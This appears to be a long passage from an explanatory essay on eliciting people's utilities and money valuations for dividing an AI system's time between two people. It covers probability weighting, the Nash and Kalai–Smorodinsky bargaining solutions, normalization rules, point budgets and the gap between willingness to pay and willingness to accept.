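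The resulting error depends on the odds in the question. Suppose Ana values every hour equally, so her true exponent is 1, but she weights probabilities in this way. A certainty-equivalent question about a 10% chance of all the time would give an exponent of 1.37, a 50% chance would give 0.80, and a 90% chance would give 0.31. *Lottery Equivalents* (McCord and de Neufville, 1986) lists this dependence on the chosen probability among the main drawbacks of the usual methods, and proposes comparing gambles with other gambles instead of with sure outcomes.

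Probability weighting can't explain why the standard gamble and the certainty equivalent give inconsistent answers. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, showed this by linking the two questions. Suppose Ana says that a guaranteed quarter of the time is as good as a 50% chance of all of it. Later, the interviewer asks what chance of all the time would be as good as a guaranteed quarter. She should answer 50% even if she distorts probabilities, because she distorts the 50% in the same way both times. Hershey and Schoemaker ran four experiments of this kind, with gains and losses and with the questions in both orders, and found serious inconsistencies in every one.

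Their explanation is that people's point of reference changes. In a standard gamble, the sure outcome is fixed, so Ana may start to think of the quarter as already hers. She then sees the gamble as a chance of gaining another three-quarters or losing the quarter. People usually give losses more weight than gains of the same size (*loss aversion*), so Ana demands better odds, and her measured utility for a quarter comes out too high. With a certainty equivalent, she has to name the sure share herself, so she is less likely to think of it as hers.

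The form of the answer may matter too. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people asked to answer with a probability pay more attention to the probabilities, and so dislike the risk more.

Random error adds to these problems. If Ana's certainty equivalent for the coin toss is 20% one day and 30% the next, her exponent moves from 0.43 to 0.58. Hershey and Schoemaker showed that even random errors can bias the whole curve when each answer is used to set the next question. The trade-off method removes the effect of distorted probabilities, but it also links questions this way, so it has the same problem.

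### Can a formula repair the answers?

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed correcting people's answers after the interview. They argue that people should decide by expected utility but don't answer questions that way, so the analyst should interpret the answers with prospect theory and then use the corrected utilities in an ordinary expected-utility calculation. They recommend this when the analyst can't go back to the person and resolve the inconsistencies together.

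For a certainty equivalent in which Ana sees only gains, the corrected utility is u = w(p). In a standard gamble, she compares a gain of 1 − u with a loss of u. If λ measures how much more heavily losses count, she is indifferent when

w⁺(p) · (1 − u) = λ · w⁻(1 − p) · u,

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses. Solving for u gives

u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ · w⁻(1 − p)].

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated λ at 2.25 and γ for losses at 0.69. Someone with these values and a true exponent of 0.62 would say that a quarter of the time is as good as a 50% chance of all of it. But in a standard gamble, she would demand a 70% chance of all the time before giving up a quarter. Without correction, these answers give exponents of 0.50 and 0.26. The correction formulas turn both answers into a utility of 0.42 for a quarter of the time, which gives the true exponent of 0.62.

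Bleichrodt and colleagues removed the discrepancy between the two methods in their own experiment by using Tversky and Kahneman's values. But the correction depends on numbers that researchers still dispute. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) reports a λ of 1.31 from a review of 17 studies of gambles with gains and losses, and a higher value from a larger review, though still below Tversky and Kahneman's figure. If the analyst used 1.31 for the person above, her standard-gamble answer would give an exponent of 0.43 instead of 0.62. Some papers claim that loss aversion disappears when stakes are small. Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory’s loss aversion is robust to stake size*, reply that those papers use a definition of loss aversion that may confuse it with other parts of prospect theory.

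The formulas also did less well in a wider test. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005), 65 economics students valued two states of health in five ways, in sessions at least a week apart. A person in state A has some problems with walking and washing, moderate pain and moderate anxiety. The table shows the median answers for 24 years in state A. The utilities are calculated from those medians, with death at 0, full health at 1 and every year counted equally.

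| Option 1 | Option 2 (otherwise death) | Median answer | Utility of state A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years in A for certain | **?** chance of 24 healthy years | 68% | 0.68 |
| **?** years in A for certain | the student's own chance from the standard gamble, of 24 healthy years | 27 years | 0.60 |
| 24 years in A for certain | the same chance of **?** healthy years | 28 years | 0.79 |
| 35% chance of 24 years in A, otherwise death | **?** chance of 24 healthy years | 17% | 0.49 |
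| 35% chance of 24 years in A, otherwise death | 35% chance of **?** healthy years | 11 years | 0.46 |

People's answers implied a much higher utility for state A when one option was certain than when both were risky. The two comparisons between gambles gave utilities that didn't differ significantly, which supports McCord and de Neufville's proposal. But this agreement depended on counting every year of life equally, and it disappeared when Bleichrodt and colleagues fitted curved utilities for length of life.

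Under expected utility, between six and nine of the ten pairs of methods differed significantly, depending on the state of health and the number of years. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values for prospect theory, between four and seven still did. With the values that best fitted these students, between one and four did. So prospect theory explains much of the disagreement, but an analyst who uses parameters estimated from other people can't expect the methods to agree.

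### Health states without gambles

Health economists have the most practice at turning such answers into decisions, because they use the utilities to compare treatments. Besides the standard gamble, they often use the *time trade-off*, which asks how many healthy years would be as good as a longer time in poor health. If 18 healthy years are as good as 24 years in some state, that state's utility is usually calculated as 18/24 = 0.75. They also use rating scales, on which people mark the state from 0 to 100.

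The standard gamble usually gives the highest utilities and the rating scale the lowest, with the time trade-off in between. The time trade-off involves no risk, so probability weighting can't distort it, but the usual calculation assumes that every year is worth the same. If the utility of x years is √x, an answer of 18 years out of 24 implies a utility of 0.87 instead of 0.75. Rating scales are the easiest to use, but Wakker and Deneffe point out that nothing in the theory connects a rating to a vNM utility. Someone who rates a state at 50, halfway along the scale, might not exchange it for a coin toss between full health and death.

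### Do people give the same answers again?

A method could get everyone's utility curve wrong and still rank people correctly from most to least cautious. An analyst could then correct everyone by the same amount. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The risk elicitation puzzle* with 1,507 people, who each completed six tasks with real money at stake. Participants chose between lotteries in some tasks, and in others they pumped up a simulated balloon that could burst or turned over cards for points.

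The order was not stable across tasks. Rank correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Only 13% of participants were on the same side of risk neutrality in all six tasks, compared with about 9% when the researchers shuffled the answers at random. Correcting for measurement error and for differences in numeracy hardly changed these results.

Fitting prospect theory to each person didn't help either. Pedroni and colleagues estimated each person's loss aversion and the bend of their utility curve from three of the tasks, and the estimates from one task were almost unrelated to those from another. Median loss aversion (λ) was 1.64 in one lottery task, 1.36 in another and 0.43 in the card task, where the typical person gave gains more weight than losses. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct their risk preferences as they answer, in a way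 that depends on the task. If they are right, a better questionnaire may not be enough to find Ana's utility curve, because she may not have one before she is asked.

Several of these tasks are very different from an interview about shares of a system's time, so low agreement between a balloon game and a lottery might be weak evidence about how well two careful interviews would agree. Repeating the same task is a fairer test. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data from 579,114 respondents in 33 long-running panels for their paper on risk measures, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. It was 0.61 for questions about how willing people are to take risks, but only 0.25 for choices between gambles and similar tasks. Among those tasks,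 investment choices were the most reliable, at 0.33. Agreement between different measures was also low.

*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025), a study of three measures of attitudes to uncertainty, gives the usual standards. Two measures of the same trait should have a correlation of at least 0.5, and results from the same measure taken a week or two apart should have a correlation of about 0.8. The gamble tasks fall well short of both. The self-reports are steadier, but a utility curve can't be derived from a rating such as 7 out of 10 for willingness to take risks.

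### How far off is one person's curve?

We can combine two of these results to roughly estimate the random error in a single interview. In Wakker and Deneffe's investment experiment, the trade-off midpoint averaged 47.5% of the way up the range, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points between people. If those answers were about as reliable as the investment choices in the panels, random error would have a standard deviation of about 11 points. A person whose true exponent is 0.93 would then get an estimate between 0.70 and 1.28 in about two-thirds of interviews.

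Repeating the interview should help, because independent errors average out. Averaging about eight independent interviews would raise reliability from 0.33 to 0.8. But people remember their earlier answers, so repeated interviews may not be independent, and Bagaïni and colleagues found that the number of items in a measure explained almost none of the differences in stability. An analyst could also move each person's estimate towards the group average. At a reliability of 0.33, the best guess lies two-thirds of the way from the person's own answer to that average, so Ana's bargaining position would depend more on other people's answers than on hers.

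Neither approach removes the error that comes from the method. For years of life, that error moved the average exponent from 0.89 to 0.46. Ana gave a single answer, that having a quarter of the time for certain is as good as a coin toss for all of it. A random error of 11 points either way in that answer gives exponents from 0.36 to 0.67. If she also weights probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman's typical participant did, the range becomes 0.45 to 0.84.

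## How are each person's best and worst outcomes found and put on a common scale?

In most of Ana's gambles, she would get either all of the system's time or none of it, and those two outcomes were easy to name. There is no obvious equivalent of "all" for an AI system that can write software, plan trips and run experiments, and Ana may not know the best thing it could do for her. The KS solution depends on that best outcome, as do several rules that put people's utilities on a common scale before adding them.

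### When a new best outcome matters

Suppose Ana and Ben can reach any pair of utilities up to 1/2 for her and 1 for him, and both get 0 if they don't agree. Both solutions give (1/2, 1), the most each person can get. Someone then finds a new use for the system that gives Ana 1 and Ben 0. With lotteries, the feasible set now has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1/2, 1) and (0, 1).

On the new edge, from (1/2, 1) to (1, 0), Ben's utility is 2 − 2uA. The Nash product uA(2 − 2uA) is largest at uA = 1/2, so the Nash solution stays at (1/2, 1). But the ideal point has moved to (1, 1), so the KS solution requires uA = 2 − 2uA, which gives each person 2/3. Ana and Ben can reach this outcome by drawing lots, with a two-thirds chance of the old outcome and a one-third chance of the new use. The discovery of the new use therefore lowers Ben's utility from 1 to 2/3, although the new use is worth nothing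 to him.

Such discoveries can still sometimes move the Nash solution. An analyst can test a new outcome by dividing each person's gain from it by their gain at the current solution and adding the two ratios. If the total is above 2, some lottery between the new outcome and the current solution has a larger product of gains, and the solution moves. An outcome that gives Ben no gain matters only if it gives Ana more than twice her current gain. In the example it gives her exactly twice, so the solution doesn't move. An analyst using the Nash solution doesn't have to find Ana's best outcome, but does need some confidence that no overlooked outcome has a total above 2.

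### Finding the best outcome

The simplest way to find Ana's best outcome is to ask her what she would have the system do if only her preferences counted. Her answer depends on how well she knows the system.

*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) uses a gamble in which nobody has to name the best outcome. In its bargaining procedure, a person can turn down a proposal in return for a chance p of choosing any outcome they like. Otherwise, everyone gets the disagreement outcome. If the person finds the proposal and the gamble equally good, the proposal is worth p on a scale from 0 for disagreement to 1 for their best outcome. The procedure assumes that everyone knows everyone else's utilities, but an interviewer could ask people to compare a proposal with the gamble without that assumption. Ana, whose exponent is 0.5, would say that getting half of the time is as good as a 71% chance of choosing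 freely.

These answers are the fractions in the KS formula, so the KS solution is the efficient outcome for which Ana and Ben would give the same p. The Nash solution is the outcome with the largest product of their two answers. But the question is a standard gamble, so it has all the biases of that method. Ana also has to guess what she would choose. If she overlooks the best use of the system, every other outcome looks closer to her best than it is, and the KS solution gives her too little.

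Designers could instead have the system list the things it could do, predict Ana's utility for each and take the highest prediction. That number will usually be too high, because the system is more likely to pick options whose utility it has overestimated. If 100 options are equally good and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest prediction is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the true utility. Asking Ana afresh about the top few options would remove much of this bias.

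A more expensive method is to train a version of the system on Ana's judgments alone and ask her how good its work is. This shows what the system can do for her, but it requires a separate training run for each person. The separate utilities that Zhong and colleagues estimate for each party could guide the training. If the training goes badly, the method will underestimate her best outcome. The training can also produce work that scores well on the estimated utilities but doesn't please Ana, so she still has to judge the results herself.

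### Which outcomes count

People may name outcomes that the system can't produce. Suppose that, before the discovery in the first example, Ana had wrongly believed she could get a utility of 1. The line from (0, 0) to the supposed ideal point (1, 1) would leave the feasible set at (1/2, 1/2). Ben would lose half his utility, and Ana would gain nothing.

Options that nobody has thought of cause the opposite error. An analyst can recalculate whenever someone finds a new option, but under the KS solution this rewards people for finding outcomes that only they like, as when Ana's discovery raised her utility from 1/2 to 2/3.

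A person's best outcome may also be one that would leave someone else worse off than no agreement. The ideal point excludes such outcomes because the other person would reject them, as the lecture notes *Barganing solutions* (2026) point out. Suppose Ana and Ben each value every hour equally, but Ana would most like the system to read Ben's private files, which would give her 1.5 and him −0.5. If this counted as her best outcome, the KS condition would become x/1.5 = 1 − x, and she would get 60% of the time instead of half because she wanted something Ben would never accept.

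Lotteries can make such outcomes possible again. Ben might accept some chance that the system reads his files if he gets all of its time otherwise. With these numbers, the highest chance he would accept is two-thirds, which gives Ana an expected utility of 1, no more than she could get without the files. If he minded the system reading his files less, the lottery would raise her best attainable utility above 1. Designers who consider an outcome off limits therefore have to exclude it before they allow lotteries.

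The ideal point also depends on the disagreement point. If Ben could keep 20% of the time without an agreement, Ana's best outcome would be 80%. Misjudging what Ben gets without an agreement therefore also means misjudging the most Ana could gain.

### One set of answers, two scales

Unlike the Nash and KS solutions, a rule that adds people's utilities needs a common unit, which a *normalization* provides. *Relative utilitarianism* scales each person's vNM utilities to run from 0 to 1, then chooses the outcome with the highest sum. Its versions differ in which outcome they set to 0 for each person.

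Suppose Ana and Ben give the following utilities for two plans and two other outcomes, each on their own scale from 0 to 100. Ana loses her files in the shutdown. Ben has no files on the system, so a shutdown is no worse for him than no agreement.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Sum if worst = 0, best = 1 | Sum if no agreement = 0, best = 1 | Product of gains over no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
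| Plan 1 | 100 | 60 | 1.60 | **1.60** | **2,400** |
| Plan 2 | 70 | 100 | **1.70** | 1.25 | 1,000 |
| No agreement | 60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | below no agreement |

The sum of utilities is higher for plan 2 if each person's scale starts at their worst outcome, but higher for plan 1 if it starts at no agreement. The result changes because Ana's 30-point preference for plan 1 goes from three-tenths of her scale to three-quarters. The Nash solution is plan 1 on either scale because the disagreement point stays the same.

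If we delete the shutdown from the list, failing to agree becomes Ana's worst outcome and both sums favour plan 1. So an outcome that neither person wants can decide which plan wins. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024) recounts that Kenneth Arrow made this complaint about worst-to-best scaling in 1951 and called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory".

Gonczarowski and Segev propose measuring each person's range over the efficient outcomes only. Removing the shutdown from the options then makes no difference, and nobody has to specify a disagreement point. But when two people have only two efficient outcomes, as here, each plan gets 1 from one person and 0 from the other, so the result is always a tie.

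The worst efficient outcome can also be hard to find. If each person is to receive one object, Ana's best efficient outcome is her favourite object. To find her worst, Gonczarowski and Segev go through the objects from her least favourite up, stopping at the first object for which everyone else could be given something they prefer to it. This is quick even with many people, although checking whether some efficient allocation gives Ana a particular object is in general computationally intractable.

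### The case for scaling by range

Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One of these, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's choice between two outcomes to depend only on how people rank those two, and it differs from Nash's condition of the same name. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, weaken Arrow's conditions, chiefly by letting society respond to how intensely people prefer one outcome to another. They prove that the only rule that meets the weaker conditions is to scale each person's vNM utilities from 0 to 1 and add them.

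Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler version of the argument. Suppose a planner moves a little probability from Ana's worst outcome to her best. Börgers and Choo consider how much probability would have to move from Ben's best outcome to his worst to leave the planner indifferent. They assume that this amount depends only on Ana's and Ben's preferences, and that it doesn't change when people revise their views only of outcomes that everybody considers equivalent to lotteries over the others. They also assume that the planner treats everyone alike and favours whatever everyone favours. These assumptions imply that the two amounts of probability are always equal, which gives everyone's 0-to-1 scale the same weight.

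The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many outcomes as people. Börgers and Choo present it as an account of what a planner's choices would reveal, not of how a planner should compare people.

These results don't settle how bad the worst outcome should be. Gonczarowski and Segev report that Dhillon and Mertens assume a set of alternatives wide enough to include everyone's best and worst outcomes in a "universal" set. That answers Arrow's complaint, since nobody can add a worse outcome later. But it also means asking Ana about the worst thing that could ever happen to her. If she fears a catastrophe that Ben doesn't much mind, the difference between plans 1 and 2 becomes almost zero on her scale, and Ben's preference determines which plan is chosen.

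Peitler measures from the disagreement point instead, and argues from the vNM assumptions. Suppose an arbitrator has to give an indivisible item to one of two people. The Nash and KS solutions both select a coin toss, so the arbitrator must strictly prefer the toss to either direct award. But the expected utility of the toss lies between the utilities of the two awards, so the arbitrator can't prefer it to both. Peitler therefore requires that a chosen outcome stays chosen when lotteries become available, and that a lottery between two chosen outcomes is chosen too.

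The proof resembles Nash's. It sets each person's disagreement utility to 0 and their best to 1, and starts with a case where the only efficient outcomes are (1, x) and (x, 1). These are mirror images, so a rule that treats people alike has to choose both. When lotteries are allowed, it also has to choose every lottery between them, which gives the line uA + uB = 1 + x. Any other feasible set with the same ideal point and a highest sum of 1 + x fits inside the set with lotteries. Peitler assumes that removing outcomes without moving the ideal point doesn't change the ranking of the rest, so the rule has to choose the outcomes with the highest sum in the smaller set too.

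Many people think the coin toss is fairer than a direct award. Peitler replies that they may be thinking of cases where people care about the procedure, where the arbitrator might be biased, or where the toss only breaks a tie. To set these cases aside, Peitler supposes that drawing lots has a 90% chance of destroying the item. The Nash and KS solutions still select the draw, which leaves each person with a 5% chance of getting the item. Relative utilitarianism rules out a draw that loses any of the item's value.

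That example counts against the Nash and KS solutions, but the sum has a serious problem in the case of Ana and Ben. If both value every hour equally, x + (1 − x) is always 1, so every division is equally good, including one that gives Ben all the time. If Ana's exponent is 0.99 and Ben's is 1, the sum is largest when she gets 37%, and swapping the exponents raises her share to 63%. The Nash share stays close to 50% in both cases. Interviews can't distinguish an exponent of 0.99 from 1, so using the sum to divide something like time requires more accurate utilities than anyone can measure.

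### Giving people an equal say

Another objection to range scaling is that it favours people who sort outcomes into good and bad. Suppose Ana rates every outcome either 1 or 0. Ben rates a dream project 1 and the loss of all his data 0, and he rates everything else between 0.45 and 0.55. In an everyday choice between an outcome Ana rates 1 and one she rates 0, Ben's ratings differ by at most 0.1, so her preference counts at least ten times as much as his.

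Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord make this objection in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. The paper is mainly about a person unsure which moral theory is right, but it uses the same mathematics as for comparing people. In its example, Sophie gives 1% credence to a theory that forbids all lying and 99% to a utilitarian theory in which the worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. With range scaling, one lie is as bad on the first theory as those ten billion lives are on the second, so Sophie shouldn't lie even to save her family from a murderer.

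Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for giving everyone's utilities the same variance instead. If we write a person's utilities for n outcomes as a point in n-dimensional space, people who are indifferent between all outcomes lie on a single line. The distance from any person's point to this line is proportional to the standard deviation of their utilities. On this view, people have an equal say when their points are the same distance from the line, so their utilities must have equal variance. Other ways of measuring distance lead to range scaling or to equalizing the average distance from the median. They prefer variance partly because it also follows from a second argument, based on how much a small increase in a voter's weight would improve the result for that voter.

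Equal variance doesn't solve the problem in the table. If all four outcomes count equally, it favours plan 2, but if we delete the shutdown, it favours plan 1. Listing an outcome twice also changes the variance, so someone has to decide how much weight each outcome gets.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that any such method leads to cycles if it sets the scales anew for each decision. With only two outcomes, each person's favourite gets the same advantage over the other, so adding the utilities amounts to a majority vote. If three people rank the outcomes ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore set the scales once, across all the decisions that might arise. They admit that this is much harder in practice. Ana would have to answer questions about many outcomes that are not part of her dispute with Ben.

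Normalization also stops one person from dominating a sum by reporting enormous utilities, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out. But according to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, people can still sometimes gain by lying under any normalization that leads to efficient outcomes, unless one person decides everything.

### Point budgets

A point budget is easier to explain than a variance. In Adjusted Winner, which Steven Brams and Alan Taylor developed in the 1990s, two people each spread 100 points over the items they are dividing. Each item first goes to the person who gave it more points. The person who is ahead then hands over items, or parts of items, until both have the same number of points, starting with the items for which the ratio of the two people's points is closest to 1.

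| Item | Ana's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime hours | 60 | 40 |
| Storage | 25 | 20 |
| Technical support | 15 | 40 |

Ana starts with the daytime hours and the storage, worth 85 points to her, and Ben starts with the support, worth 40 to him. Ana gives Ben the storage first because it has the lower ratio of her points to his (1.25, against 1.5 for the daytime hours), and both end up with 60 points. This is the KS solution if getting nothing is the disagreement outcome and utilities add up across items. Because of the point budget, getting everything is worth 100 points to each person, so no separate question is needed to find the ideal point.

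Spliddit, a fair-division website that computer scientists launched in 2014, asked users to spread 1,000 points over indivisible goods and looked for the allocation with the largest product of their point totals. In the table, that allocation also gives Ana the daytime hours and Ben the rest, with a product of 3,600. If they could split the storage, the Nash solution would give Ana 30% of it. The product rule gives the same result even if one person has a larger budget of points, but in Adjusted Winner, doubling all of Ana's points would leave her with fewer of the items.

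Both methods assume that a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its parts. If storage is useless to Ana without the daytime hours, no division of 100 points among the three items describes her preferences. People also assign the points without comparing gambles, so the points may not be vNM utilities.

Amartya Sen mentioned a budget over whole outcomes instead of items, in which each person's worst outcome gets 0 and all their utilities add up to 1. If there are ten outcomes, someone who wants only one of them gives it 1, while someone who likes nine of them equally gives each 1/9. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this budget because it favours people for whom most outcomes are nearly as bad as the worst.

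## Can money measure how much people care?

Unlike points, money has uses outside the division, so an offer of money can show what a person would give up elsewhere to get a better share. If Ana offers $50 for more of the system's time, she has compared that time with everything else $50 could buy her. *Willingness to pay (WTP)* is the most a person would pay to get a thing, and *willingness to accept (WTA)* is the least they would take to give it up.

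### When a sum of money works as a utility

Suppose Ana's utility for a share x of the time and an amount of money m is v(x) + c·m, where c is a constant. Economists call this *quasi-linear utility*. It means that an extra dollar is worth the same to her however much she has. The most she would pay for a share x, if she starts with none, solves

v(x) + c·(m − WTP) = v(0) + c·m,

which gives WTP = [v(x) − v(0)]/c. The least she would take to give the share up again is the same amount. Both sums are her utility for the time in a different unit, and the Nash and KS solutions ignore the unit. The formula also has to describe her choices among gambles, so she must be neutral to risks about money. If she isn't, her WTP and WTA can agree with each other and still differ from her vNM utility.

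Quasi-linear utility is a reasonable approximation when the sums are small compared with what a person has. Suppose instead that the utility of money is ln m, where m is the amount a person has to spend each month, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Ana has $2,000 a month and Ben has $20,000. Suppose also that full-time use of the system would add 0.1 to either person's utility, so their stakes are equal. Ana would then pay up to 2,000 × (1 − e^(−0.1)), or about $190 a month, and Ben would pay up to about $1,903. A rule that maximizes total willingness to pay gives Ben all of the system's time, although he cares no more about it than Ana does.

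In 2023, the US government issued guidance that let federal agencies correct for this by giving more weight to a poorer person's dollar. Under the suggested formula, one of Ana's dollars would count about 25 times as much as one of Ben's. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance, which has no such weights.

The Nash and KS solutions don't need the weights. If Ben's sums are ten times Ana's for every share of the time, the factor of ten cancels and each gets half the time. But wealth can also bend the curve, and that effect doesn't cancel. Suppose Ana runs her clinic on the system, so full-time use adds 2 to her utility, 20 times as much as it adds to Ben's. Each still values every hour the same as any other.

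| | Half of the time | All of the time | Half as a part of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's WTP | $1,264 | $1,729 | 73% |
| Ben's WTP | $975 | $1,903 | 51% |
| Ana's WTA | $3,437 | $12,778 | 27% |
| Ben's WTA | $1,025 | $2,103 | 49% |

Ana offers less than Ben for all the time because she has only $2,000. Paying for the first half would use up most of what she can spend, so her WTP rises much less for the second half. With their true utilities, the Nash and KS solutions would both give each of them half the time. If we use WTP as the utility instead, Nash gives Ana 40% and KS gives her 39%. If we use WTA, the curves bend the other way, as they do for people who like risk, and both solutions choose a coin toss in which the winner gets all the time. Using WTP therefore disadvantages people whose stakes are large compared with their budget, even under rules that don't compare utilities between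 people.

### The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure

Ana may also understate her WTP because she hopes for a lower price. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure in 1964 that takes away this motive. To find out what an hour of the system's time is worth to Ana, an interviewer would proceed as follows:

1. Ana states the most she would pay for the hour.
2. The interviewer draws a price at random.
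3. If the price is no higher than the sum she stated, she buys the hour at the drawn price. If it is higher, she keeps her money and doesn't get the hour.

Suppose the hour is worth $30 to her. If she says $20 and the price is $25, she misses a purchase that would have left her $5 better off. If she says $40 and the price is $35, she has to pay $35 for something worth $30 to her. If the price falls outside the range between her answer and $30, the result is the same as if she had said $30. So no other answer does better than $30, however likely she thinks each price is. To measure WTA, the interviewer gives her the hour first, and she sells it if the drawn price is at least as high as the sum she asks for.

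This reasoning assumes that nothing else depends on her answer. If Ana knows that the interviewer will also enter her answer into a bargaining formula, she may again have a reason to misstate it.

People also have to understand the procedure. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (Bartling, Engl and Weber, 2014) describes an experiment in which Timothy Cason and Charles Plott gave people a card that the experimenter would redeem for $2. The drawn price could be anything up to $8. The best answer was to ask for $2, but 83% of people were more than five cents off, and 69% still were after feedback and another try. They tended to ask for too much.

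Bartling and colleagues used a clearer version with 140 students in Zurich. The students saw a list of 21 prices, from 0 to 20 Swiss francs, and chose at each price whether to trade. They had to work out what they would earn at every price before continuing. For a card worth 8.50 francs, 70.5% switched between trading and not trading at the right point in the list.

### Why people ask for more than they would pay

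For small purchases, WTP and WTA should be nearly equal even if utility isn't quasi-linear. Ben's WTA for full-time use of the system, which costs him almost a tenth of his budget, is only 11% above his WTP. Experimenters find much larger gaps.

In *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, Horowitz and McConnell (1999; final version 2002) collected 45 studies of goods ranging from coffee mugs to nuclear waste sites. Willingness to accept (WTA) averaged 7.2 times willingness to pay (WTP), with a median ratio of 2.6. The average ratio was about 10 for public goods and for health and safety, 2.9 for ordinary private goods and 2.1 for lotteries. In *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, Tunçel and Hammitt (2014) found a lower average ratio of 3.28, with 6.23 for environmental goods and 5.09 for health and safety. They analysed the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of extreme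 values.

Careless surveys don't seem to be the cause. Horowitz and McConnell found that experiments with real money had about the same ratios as hypothetical ones, and that procedures designed to reward honest answers had higher ratios. Students had lower ratios than the general public, so the use of undergraduates as subjects doesn't explain the results either.

The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that standard theory allows a large gap when a good has no close substitute. Ana's budget limits what she can pay for the system but not what she can ask for it. In the table, her WTA for all of the time is more than seven times her WTP. If she could rent an equally good system for $300 a month, both would fall to $300, because she wouldn't pay more than that for this one and could replace it for that much if she sold it. Hanemann's argument fits the high ratios for public goods and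 health, which people can't easily replace. It can't explain why people ask two or three times as much for a mug as they would pay, since mugs are cheap and shops sell similar ones.

The usual psychological explanation is the *endowment effect*, in which people value a thing more once they own it, perhaps because they experience selling it as a loss. Plott and Zeiler, in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005), suspected that the gap arose because people misunderstood the procedure. When they trained people thoroughly in the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, with paid practice rounds, before asking them to value mugs, the gap disappeared.

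The practice rounds used lotteries and did show a gap. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden repeated the experiment in *The Willingness to Pay—Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions* (2011) and again found no gap for mugs but a persistent one for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler replied in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* (2010) that they had never claimed to remove every gap. They argued that the lottery answers were unreliable because people gave them while still learning, and that buyers and sellers may have formed different beliefs about the same lottery.

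Later experiments weakened even the result for mugs. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, used the same training and still found a gap for mugs, as well as one for USB sticks. Bartling and colleagues had their students value a box of chocolates after the card, and sellers asked for about twice as much as buyers offered. The gap was about as large among students who had priced the card and calculated their earnings correctly. Misunderstanding can create a gap, as Cason and Plott's card shows, but people who understand the procedure have one too.

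### Can we convert one into the other?

The gap between WTA and WTP matters for a bargain because the ratio varies between goods. If everyone's WTA were three times their WTP for everything, the factor of three would cancel. Suppose Ana would pay $100 for extra hours and $50 to keep her files private. If her ratios for hours and privacy matched Horowitz and McConnell's averages for ordinary and public goods respectively, she would ask for $292 to give up the hours and $520 to give up the privacy. The hours matter twice as much as privacy when measured by WTP, but little more than half as much when measured by WTA.

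The gap also varies between people. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, surveyed 4,000 US adults with real payments. Each person could sell two lottery tickets and, elsewhere in the survey, buy the same tickets. A typical ticket gave a 50% chance of about $10. On average, people asked for 90% of a ticket's expected value when selling and offered 68% when buying. However, 30% offered more than they asked for.

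People who asked for more money to give something up (willingness to accept, or WTA) did not tend to offer more to get it (willingness to pay, or WTP). After correcting for measurement error, Chapman and colleagues found a correlation of −0.11 between WTA and WTP. In five earlier experiments with 790 participants, the correlation was 0.13. Noise alone doesn't explain the low correlation, because people's answers to two questions of the same kind had correlations between 0.64 and 0.83.

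WTA was instead associated with people's certainty equivalents for gambles, and WTP with their answers when asked how good a gamble would have to be to match a fixed sum of money. This fits Hershey and Schoemaker's idea that people treat the fixed option in a question as already theirs, so that they are in effect selling a fixed gamble or using a fixed sum to buy one.

Chapman and colleagues found almost no relationship between a person's loss aversion and the gap between their WTP and WTA, although some studies of students and of people in Germany have found one. Correcting the gap with a person's measured loss aversion, as Bleichrodt and colleagues did for gambles, may therefore not work. The experiment by Chapman and colleagues does show that multiplying someone's WTP by the average ratio of WTA to WTP gives a poor estimate of their WTA. Because participants valued single tickets, it doesn't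 show whether the shape of a person's utility curve also depends on which question the interviewer asks.

### Which question does a bargain call for?

Both solutions measure gains from the disagreement point, so the right question depends on what each person would have without an agreement. If neither Ana nor Ben could use the system without one, every hour would be a gain, and the interviewer should ask each of them how much they would pay for it. If Ben owns the licence and would keep the system, the interviewer should ask him how much money he would accept for the hours he gives up, and ask Ana how much she would pay for the hours she gets.

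Suppose Ben owns the system. He would pay $10 for another hour of using it but would want $20 to give one up. Ana would pay $15 for an hour. An interviewer who asks Ben only what he would pay will conclude that both gain if Ana buys hours from him at $12. But Ben would rather keep his hours than sell them at that price, so the agreement would leave him worse off than no agreement.

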